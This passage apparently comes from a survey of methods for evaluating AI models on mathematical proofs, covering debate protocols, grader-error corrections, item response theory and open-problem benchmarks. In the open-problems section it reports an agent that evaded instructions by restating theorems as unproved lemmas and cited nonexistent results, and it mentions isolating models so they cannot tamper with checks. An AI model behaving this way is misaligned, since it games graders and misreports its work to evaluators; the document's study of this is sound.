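- B must actually find the wrong step. The theorem shows that an honest debater could do so, but not that a particular language model will.

Debate also needs more human judgements when people disagree about whether a step is acceptable. The number is proportional to K², where K measures how much small changes in opinion about the steps can affect the final result. In a proof, every step has to hold, so K can grow with the number of steps and cancel the reduction in judging that debate offers. Even with K = 1, which keeps the number fixed, the published protocol would need about 20 million human judgements to settle one dispute. That figure comes from a mathematical proof, and a practical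 version could probably use far fewer.

Writing out every step is also a burden, so other protocols let a debater break a claim into a few smaller ones and then argue about only one of them. A dishonest debater can choose smaller claims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both know one exists. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A critic in Marro and colleagues' benchmark could likewise be convinced that a long proof is wrong but unable to produce a witness.

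*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by making the other side look for the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can tell which part is false, the estimator can give many parts a low probability, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

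As a result, the protocol rejects correct arguments whose conclusions are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Long proofs may often be like this. If the estimator gives each step of a 100-step proof an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37 percent chance.

The current version of the paper, from July 2026, also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from how the preprint defined this sensitivity to small changes, and the last three of the six authors found and fixed it.

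### Scoring a solution by how much it helps

Three other methods do without a trusted key for the main problem. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, score a solution by how much it helps a model with related questions. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, and Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, have models set each other problems. Only some of these methods judge proofs:

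| Method | What a model submits | What decides whether it succeeds | Does it judge proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | A full solution | A rival's critique, then model or human judges | Yes |
| Consequence-Based Utility | A full solution | Whether it helps a solver find known answers to related questions | Indirectly |
| MathDuels | A number or expression | An answer checker, with a language model for disagreements | No |
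| The Token Games | An input to a program | Running the program | No |

Consequence-Based Utility is Son and colleagues' name for their score. A solver, which is another language model, reads the original problem with a candidate solution C and then attempts related questions with known answers. The utility of C is

U(C) = correct attempts at the related questions / all attempts at them.

The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that works on similar problems, while a wrong one misleads the solver or gives it nothing to use. Suppose a candidate solution proves that n(n+1) is never a square, and the related question asks for the sum of all positive n for which n(n+45) is a square. A proof that multiplies by 4 leads almost directly to the factorization of 2025 and the answer 769. A two-line proof also helps by suggesting a check of the squares between n² and (n+23)², which leaves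 22 cases to solve.

Barbeau's proof about common divisors would probably help less, since n and n+45 can share a divisor such as 3. The proof is valid but could still receive a low utility score, because the score measures how well a method carries over to other problems, not whether the proof is correct.

Son and colleagues tested the score on 70 research-level problems. Each had an expert's solution and nine AI-written ones, of which four were correct. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the solution with the highest utility was correct 76.3 percent of the time. When the same model graded the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2 percent of the time. Utility ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for direct grading. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so the gain didn't come from extra computing.

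The utility score's advantage was largest for the experts' own solutions, which were often brief. GPT-OSS-120B as a judge scored them above the average wrong solution for only 49 percent of the problems, compared with 83 percent for the utility score. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge rated above average and the utility score rated below average. Of these, 71 percent skipped steps that a reader would need. This suggests that judges overrate polished proofs whose gaps make them less useful to a solver.

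The method still needs an answer key, but for the related questions instead of the original one. Experts wrote these questions, the main problem and the solutions for about $600 per set. Language models can write the questions more cheaply, and the score still beat a judge on two sets made this way, although models had also labelled the solutions in those sets as right or wrong. On easier contest problems, direct judging's top choice was correct 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.6 percent for the score's. Son and colleagues explain that a solver who can do the related questions without help gains little from a good solution, so good and bad solutions score nearly the same.

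### Models that set each other problems

In 1535, the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. MathDuels and The Token Games have language models set problems for each other in the same way, so the problems can get harder as the models improve.

In The Token Games, a puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and a solution is an input that makes it return true. The model that sets the puzzle must also supply a solution. If that solution fails, the opponent scores a point. If it works and the opponent can't find one, the setter scores. If both succeed, the round is a draw. Running the code settles every round, so no judge is involved.

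Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds between 18 models, for about $2,400. The resulting ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five established benchmarks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the two strongest models, and they kept their order in 97 percent of the statistical resamples. Setting puzzles was harder than solving them. The setter's own solution failed for 28 percent of the puzzles, the opponent solved another 56 percent, and the remaining 16 percent or so won the setter a point.

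The code can check examples but not proofs. A model could ask for an n above 100 for which n(n+45) is a square, and 147 would be a correct answer. It could not pose the theorem that n(n+1) is never a square for positive n, because no such n would make the checking function return true, so the setter could not supply a solution. The same is true of any theorem about all the numbers in an infinite set, unless someone first reduces it to a search for a single object that a program can check.

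MathDuels allows more kinds of question, but every answer must be a single mathematical expression. Each of 19 models wrote 30 problems and attempted the problems written by the other models. Math-Verify compared their answers with the author's. If any solver disagreed with the author, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem was valid and chose the correct answer from those submitted. GPT-5.4 excluded 11 of the 570 problems. Xu and colleagues then fitted a simpler version of the logistic formula, σ(s − d), where s is the solver's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote.

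GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall rating because it wrote the hardest problems. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6 percent of the problems from these two models, the newest in the test, compared with 8.0 percent of the problems from the other models. However, every solver agreed with the model that wrote the problem in about 39 percent of cases. These problems did not help rank the models, and GPT-5.4 never checked them, so an error that all the models shared would have gone unnoticed.

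Xu and colleagues can rate problem authors separately from solvers because success depends on an answer, not on whether a critic finds an error. In future work, they want to check proofs instead of answers. That would let authors set theorems as well as calculations, but a solver could then succeed either because its proof was valid or because the checker missed a gap.

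## How should results from different formats be turned into one score?

If Lean's kernel accepts 10 percent of one model's proofs and an LLM grader accepts 27.5 percent of another's, the two models could still be equally good at proving theorems. An evaluator has to correct both rates for the graders' mistakes before comparing or averaging them.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let π be the share of a model's proofs that are valid, s the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts, and t the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. The grader's false-negative rate is then 1 − s and its false-positive rate is 1 − t. An accepted proof is either a valid one or an invalid one whose error the grader missed, so

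observed rate = s·π + (1 − t)(1 − π).

Here are the results for s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, which is close to how Claude Opus 4.7 graded Grayzel's olympiad proofs:

| True rate (%) | Observed rate (%) | Accepted proofs that are valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 27.5 | 35 |
| 40 | 50 | 76 |
| 70 | 72.5 | 92 |
| 90 | 87.5 | 98 |

Suppose a grader accepts 20 percent of invalid proofs and rejects 5 percent of valid ones. A model that never produces a valid proof would then score 20 percent. If more than 80 percent of a model's proofs are valid, the grader understates its ability, because it rejects more valid proofs than it accepts invalid ones. The grader also shrinks differences between models. Two models with true rates of 10 and 70 percent would have scores only 45 points apart.

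The last column matters most in research mathematics, where success is rare and most accepted proofs could therefore be wrong.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

π = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

For an observed rate of 27.5 percent, this is (0.275 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 10 percent. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medicine, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM graders. The result can be negative, for example when the observed rate is 15 percent. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the grader may have been stricter with these proofs than with the ones used to measure t.

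### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a grader accepts 20 percent of invalid proofs and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 16 invalid proofs is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97 percent. A model that can't prove a theorem would almost always get credit for it on pass@16.

Now suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of proving each theorem in one attempt. In 16 attempts, it has an 81 percent chance of producing a valid proof, and the grader has a more than 99 percent chance of accepting something. But somebody still has to pick one proof out. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a proof picked at random from the accepted ones is valid, counting it as a failure if the grader accepts none. With q for the observed rate and N for the number of attempts, it is

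(s·π / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

In this example the result is 34 percent. Further attempts barely help, because the chance can't rise above s·π / q, the share of accepted proofs that are valid, which is 35 percent here.

In practice, errors are not independent, partly because a model that can't prove a theorem tends to repeat the same tempting argument. If all 16 attempts used one invalid argument and the grader always gave it the same verdict, the chance of a false acceptance would be 20 percent instead of 97. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition problems were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, that share would have been about 15 percent. Repeated evaluations also share errors, so averaging 16 of them instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7 to 77.5 percent in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*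 (2026).

Theorems also differ in difficulty, so the simple formula for pass@k overestimates the chance of finding a valid proof within k attempts. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model solved the average problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, the model would have solved 96 percent of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61 percent, because it almost never succeeded on about a third of the problems.

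An acceptance deserves least trust when the theorem needs many attempts. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck responses that an automatic verifier had accepted on mathematics problems. Where the model needed two attempts to get a mixture of accepted and rejected responses, 28 percent of the accepted ones were wrong. The share rose to 35 percent where it needed three or four attempts and 49 percent where it needed five to eight. One LLM judge estimated the last figure at only 12.6 percent.

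A possible defence is to count a theorem as proved only if the grader accepts at least two attempts, as *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) does for image generators. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and independent errors, this cuts the chance of false credit in 16 attempts from 15 to 1 percent. With a false-positive rate of 20 percent, the chance falls only from 97 to 86 percent. The rule also fails if the model submits the same convincing mistake twice.

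### Correcting the score with a small expert sample

To measure s and t, the evaluator needs some proofs that experts have marked. Suppose an LLM grader reads 1,200 proofs by one model, and experts mark a random 200 of them. The grader accepted 19 of the 20 proofs that the experts found valid and 36 of the 180 that they found invalid, so s = 0.95 and t = 0.80. If the grader accepted 275 of the other 1,000 proofs, the corrected rate is 10 percent.

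Lee and colleagues' confidence interval allows for chance in both samples. Apart from a small-sample adjustment, the square of the standard error is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²·t(1 − t)/m₀ + π²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + t − 1)²,

where n is the number of proofs that only the grader read (1,000), and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of invalid and valid proofs that experts marked (180 and 20). The 95 percent interval is 10 percent plus or minus 8 points, and most of that uncertainty comes from t. An interval based on the grader's 275 acceptances alone would run from 25 to 30 percent, which looks precise and misses the corrected rate entirely.

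However, the experts' marks alone give a better estimate than the correction does. The experts marked 20 of 200 proofs as valid, which gives 10 percent, plus or minus 4 points. Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone would also have been more precise than the correction on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, with any of the seven judges they tested. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise.

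Prediction-powered inference uses the same marks more efficiently. Its improved version, PPI++, calculates

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other proofs − grader's rate in the sample).

If the grader accepted more of the other proofs than of the sample, the sample was probably unlucky, so the estimate goes up. The constant λ determines by how much. Setting it to 0 ignores the grader, setting it to 1 gives the original method (PPI), and PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. These are the 95 percent margins of error for the example, and for a stronger model with the same grader and sample sizes:

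| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correction using s and t | ±8.0 points | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±6.1 | ±5.1 |
| Experts' 200 marks alone | ±4.2 | ±6.4 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 | ±4.5 |

The LLM grader helps as much as almost 200 extra expert marks for the stronger model, but only about 50 for the weaker one, because so much of the weaker model's work that it accepts is wrong. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is always more precise than the correction when the samples are large, and that PPI++ makes the best possible use of pass-or-fail verdicts.

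PPI and PPI++ require the experts to read a random sample of the proofs under test, so sending them only suspicious-looking proofs would bias the result. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction, by contrast, still works if the share of valid proofs differs between the marked proofs and the proofs under test, provided that s and t are the same for both sets. None of these methods corrects for the experts' own mistakes, so the result estimates how experts would have marked every proof.

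### Why each model needs its own sample

Values of s and t measured on one model may not hold for another. Suppose a second model, also with a true rate of 10 percent, writes more persuasive invalid proofs, so that the grader rejects only 70 percent of them. Its observed rate is 36.5 percent. Correcting this with the old value of t gives 22 percent, more than twice the true rate.

Differences of this size are realistic. Iyengar reports that a standard set of tests for programs accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

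Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with s + t − 1 at only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

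Fiedler recommends publishing s, t and s + t − 1 for each model. If these figures look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of searching for a method that gives a better result. An evaluator who uses several formats also needs these figures for each format.

### Giving theorems different weights

Once each format has a corrected rate, the simplest single score is an average with weights fixed before the test. If a model proves 40 percent of theorems in English and 20 percent in Lean, equal weights give a score of 30 percent. This score measures performance on this mix of formats, and changing the weights could change how models rank.

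An average also counts an easy theorem as much as a hard one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, instead estimates how informative each task is. It extends the logistic rating model from the previous section with a discrimination a, which measures how sharply a theorem separates strong models from weak ones:

P(model proves theorem) = σ(a(β − b)),

where β is the model's ability and b is the theorem's difficulty. Take one model that is 1 unit above a theorem's difficulty and another that is 1 unit below it. With a = 2, their chances of proving it are 88 and 12 percent. With a = 0.5, they are 62 and 38 percent, so a single result reveals much less.

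Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the 488 Lean theorems in miniF2F. Four models made 128 attempts at each theorem. That was too few models for the usual estimation methods, so Zhang and colleagues used direct formulas. Difficulty depends on the average success rate, with an adjustment meant to make a theorem count as easier if weak models can prove it. (The published formula has the opposite effect, so its sign is probably a misprint.) For discrimination, they take each pair of models and calculate

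(difference in success rate on this theorem) / (difference in pass rate on the whole benchmark),

then average the results. If a model that proves 60 percent of the benchmark succeeds in 65 percent of its attempts at a theorem, and one that proves 20 percent succeeds in 5 percent, their ratio is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.

The test then adapts to the model. It starts with an ability score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round, it selects five theorems, favouring those with high discrimination and a predicted chance of success near one half, since a nearly certain result provides little information. The model makes 128 attempts at each theorem, and the score rises if it does better than predicted and falls if it does worse. The test ends when the score changes by less than 0.01 per round for ten consecutive rounds.

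Across ten models, this took an average of about 117 theorems per model, or 24 percent of the benchmark. The resulting ranking matched the pass@128 ranking except for one pair of models. The difficulty estimates also tracked models' success rates better than human ratings did. On theorems with both kinds of rating, six models that were not used to produce the estimates proved 74, 43, 19 and 0.5 percent of the theorems at the four estimated levels, from easiest to hardest. The same models proved between 42 and 47 percent of the theorems at each of the five human-assigned levels.

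The ability scores are less convincing. The update rule limits each round's change to 0.02, so several changes below 0.01 don't show that a score has settled. Three models stopped after 11 rounds, one more than the minimum, and all finished within 0.1 of the starting value. Zhang and colleagues argue that their scores separate similar models better than pass rates do, but a wider gap on a different scale isn't more informative without error bars.

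The method also can't rank models stronger than the four used to set the difficulties, because it gives the same difficulty to all 127 theorems that none of those four had proved. Fuller statistical models have problems with small samples too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmarks usually have far more tasks and far fewer test-takers than human exams, and that the estimates can be unreliable when the models are few or clustered in ability.

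### Linking English and Lean

Theorems posed in both English and Lean could put the two formats on one scale. An evaluator would run the same models on both versions, estimate the difficulties b_E and b_L, and fit a line:

b_L = A·b_E + B.

The line would then predict how hard a theorem available only in English would be in Lean. Grader errors have to enter the calculation as well. Combining the earlier formulas gives

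P(grader accepts) = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·σ(a(β − b)).

For Lean's kernel, s and t are practically 1, and this reduces to the ordinary formula. For an LLM grader with t = 0.80, even a model that cannot prove the theorem has a 20 percent chance of having its attempt accepted. An evaluator who ignored this would underestimate how difficult hard theorems are to prove in English.

The shared theorems should range widely in difficulty, because a theorem that every model proves, or that none does, helps little in estimating the line. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item for this purpose only if at least one reference model succeeds on it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The research-level theorems collected by Poiroux and colleagues could be used, although models may have seen the published proofs.

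Linking requires the two versions to state the same theorem and Lean to add difficulty in a regular way, which it may not do. A tactic can prove a tedious inequality in one line, while an argument that is obvious from a picture can take pages of Lean. The weakest assumption is that the extra difficulty is about the same for every model. In *MathAdv*, GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT tied on Lean proofs but were far apart on final answers, so a line fitted to general-purpose models would probably be inaccurate for specialised ones.

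Even similar tests don't always rank models the same way. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found a correlation of 0.99 between abilities estimated from two sets of school science questions, but only 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition whose format doesn't change. (The second comparison used less data.)

The fitted line can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on two versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The slope was 0.98 on one common scale and 1.98 on another. A slope of 1 would mean that the newer test only shifts the scores. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Until somebody has tested that many models on matched English and Lean theorems, two separate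 scores are safer than one linked score.

### What a comparable report has to state

A score also depends on how it counts theorems for which a model submits no proof. Suppose two models are given the same 100 theorems and the grader makes no mistakes. Model A submits 40 valid proofs and 10 invalid ones, and declines the other 50 theorems. Model B submits 45 valid proofs and 55 invalid ones.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
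|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs as a share of all theorems | 40% | 45% |
| Valid proofs as a share of submissions | 80% | 45% |
| Average of 1 for valid, 0 for none and −1 for invalid | 0.30 | −0.10 |

B wins under the first rule but loses badly under the other two, the last of which resembles First Proof's negative scores. A report should therefore give the number of valid proofs, invalid proofs and abstentions, and any penalty used, so that readers can apply a different rule.

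The report should also state how many attempts the model made and who or what chose among them. A single value of pass@k isn't enough, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256 (*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, 2026). The report should also include the limits on time, money and tokens, and the tools, which made a large difference on *Formal Conjectures*. Costa adds the benchmark version, the judge and the date, since a change in any of them can change the score even when the model stays the same.

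Evaluators should report unresolved cases separately. If graders accept 40 of 100 proofs, refute 48 and can't decide about 12, the model's score is between 40 and 52 percent, before allowing for grader errors. Counting the 12 as failures would rank this model below another that scored 45 percent, even though the first model may be better.

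## How are models tested on theorems nobody has proved?

An open problem has no answer key or reference solution, and nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. The right response may be a proof or a disproof, and an evaluator can't know in advance what either would look like. Open problems are therefore a hard test of whether an evaluation framework works regardless of the answer's format. They are also the most direct test of whether AI can add to what mathematicians know.

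### Why announced successes are weak evidence

AI companies have announced solutions to many open problems, but they have said little about how they got them. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that most such evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He wasn't dismissing the technology. The essay based on his lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), assumes that tools capable of research mathematics will arrive and asks what mathematicians want from research. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the four weaknesses he identified:

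- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost.
- They rarely publish the prompts, so mathematicians may have guided the model to an unknown degree.
- The solution, or much of it, may already be in the literature and therefore in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, which is that nobody compares different models systematically on the same problems.

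OpenAI's August 2026 announcement shows why unreported failures are a problem. The company released results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, with Lean proofs of all ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Without that number, readers can't tell whether it solved ten of the 12 problems it tried or ten of 1,000.

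Contamination can be just as hard to detect. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed more in its October release. Leech and colleagues report that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published results on 372 of them. It described 63 percent of these as full solutions, which is about 6 percent of the problems posed. It withdrew three proofs within days. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI reports that a result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute, but that average excludes the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten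 of the proofs.

A success rate can mislead even when the number of problems attempted is published. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open and succeeded on 13. *From Solvers to Research* warns that 13/700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions the agent found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

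### Accepting either a proof or a disproof

One way to grade an open problem is to ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with some unusual property. Two benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, do this. But most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. And when a problem does ask for an object, the task is impossible if no suitable object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the makers of FrontierMath: Open Problems expect 10 to 40 percent of its problems to be unsolvable for this reason. In July 2026 the makers removed two problems because the checking programs might have missed correct solutions.

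The alternative is to write the conjecture in Lean and accept a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Suppose nobody knew whether n(n+1) could be a perfect square for positive n. The evaluator would write one Lean statement, and a model could submit the two-line proof or look for a counterexample. The evaluator wouldn't need to know which to expect. (A few conjectures may have neither a proof nor a disproof from Lean's axioms, and no model could resolve those.)

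### Google DeepMind's proof search

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the first large test of this kind, using Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system. Its basic agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit a Lean file repeatedly in response to Lean's error messages. The full version can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, a specialised prover, and keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks these proofs so that the search can concentrate on the promising ones.

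Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of their agent on all 353 Erdős statements that *Formal Conjectures* then contained, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per problem. It proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Experts then confirmed that each of the nine Lean statements matched the original conjecture. The basic agent later resolved the same nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The comparison covered only problems the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved others.

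According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven Erdős problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The answer to problem 741 depended on what Erdős meant by the "density" of a set. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open.

In its failed attempts, the agent often reduced the theorem to one unproved lemma that restated it in slightly different words, even when its instructions forbade this. Other unfinished proofs relied on "established results" that didn't exist. A grader who gave partial credit for a nearly complete file would have rewarded both kinds of failure.

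Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had selected and translated into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. It resolved 44 of the conjectures.

### OEIS Open

Adamczewski turned the same 492 conjectures into a benchmark, OEIS Open, which uses isolated containers to keep models from tampering with the check. The benchmark can be run on any model, with simple tools and one attempt per conjecture. With a limit of $50 per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 43 percent.

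One of these problems is a conjecture, proposed in 2025, that when 1², 2², …, n² are each divided by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, below the limit of 12. A Claude model proved the conjecture for every n, at a cost of $86. For $56, it disproved a 2013 conjecture about the remainders of the numbers 2^k − k with a counterexample at n = 550,172, a case so large that checking small ones would have made the conjecture look true.

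Opus 4.8 resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus had, with a much simpler program around it. Adamczewski takes this as a reason to give models simple tools and let them choose how to work. But Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used, so the newer model may explain the difference. Within OEIS Open, a more elaborate agent did no better than the simple one, and giving models 476,000 mathematics papers to search did not improve results.

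Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points. Successful attempts by Opus 4.8 cost $10 on average. If failed attempts are included and each used its full $50 budget, the cost rises to about $127 per resolved conjecture.

Human reviewers found no translation errors in the 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved. Adamczewski didn't review the others and thinks some are probably mistranslated. Mistranslated statements tend to be easier to resolve, so a few of Opus 4.8's 147 resolutions may not settle the original conjectures. Most of the conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians. One prolific author proposed 37 percent of them, and the encyclopedia lists no references on the sequence for 47 percent.

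### FrontierMath Erdős

To test models on problems that mathematicians care about, Adamczewski worked with Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems. Bloom chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures written in Lean. Models get one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and comparator checks the proofs.

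A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none, and neither did OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two successes against none would normally be weak evidence of a difference, since two equally good models with two successes between them would both have them on the same side about half the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. These are all its successes:

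| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed on both, so its lead on these two is very unlikely to be luck. The other three successes show how much a score depends on the budget and the number of attempts. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

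Problem 1, from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

Problem 74 shows why a disproof may need as much proof as a theorem. The conjecture was that, however strictly we define "very nearly two-colourable", some infinite network meets the definition but needs infinitely many colours to give linked points different colours. Astra found a definition strict enough that three colours are always enough. That is a counterexample, but no program can check it by testing cases, because it is a claim about every network that meets the definition.

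The low scores partly reflect the cost of writing Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, that an OpenAI model had solved with an 18-page English proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A model that found such a proof during the benchmark would probably run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

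Difficulty matters more, though. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 percent of the OEIS sample at $200 but none of Bloom's problems at $300, although both tests required Lean. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard questions with known answers. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on such questions and still fail on almost all important open problems.

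By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The 3 percent therefore describes one model with a fixed budget, not the most that AI could do. Published solutions will also end up in training data. To address this, Epoch AI removes the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compares all models on the rest, which leaves fewer problems each time.

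### Randomly chosen conjectures in ordinary language

Jenne and colleagues started from a collection of conjectures in recent mathematics papers and used language models to remove the ones that were no longer open, which left 1,924. They then picked 200 of the papers at random and took one remaining conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures wouldn't dominate. They avoided using Lean or having an expert choose the problems.

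GPT-5.6 Sol made the first of the three passes. Each later pass used a stronger model, which was given the conjectures still unresolved and the earlier attempts at them. The prompt for the first attempt included a warning that a proof with a gap was much worse than an honest "unresolved".

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
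| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

The reviewing model passed 84 percent of the 125 results, but how many are valid depends on its false-positive rate, which nobody has measured on these conjectures. If the model accepts 95 percent of valid results, about 107 of the 125 are valid at a false-positive rate of 20 percent, and about 70 at a rate of 70 percent. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

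Many of the results were also modest. A language model judged that about 60 percent of the counterexamples from the first two rounds were standard examples a specialist would try immediately, and that five of Astra's six used a less obvious construction. Nine of the proofs were of conjectures already settled in a later paper or revision, although three of those used an independent argument. The filter for open problems had therefore let some solved ones through, and the first model could search the web.

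### Correctness, coverage and importance

| Test | How the problems were chosen | Best result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős problems | Every statement then available in Lean | 9 of 353 | Lean, then experts on the statements |
| OEIS Open | Gemini's selection from an encyclopedia | 147 of 492 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom's judgement | 2 of 68 | Lean |
| Jenne and colleagues | At random from recent papers | 125 of 200 proposed | The same language model |

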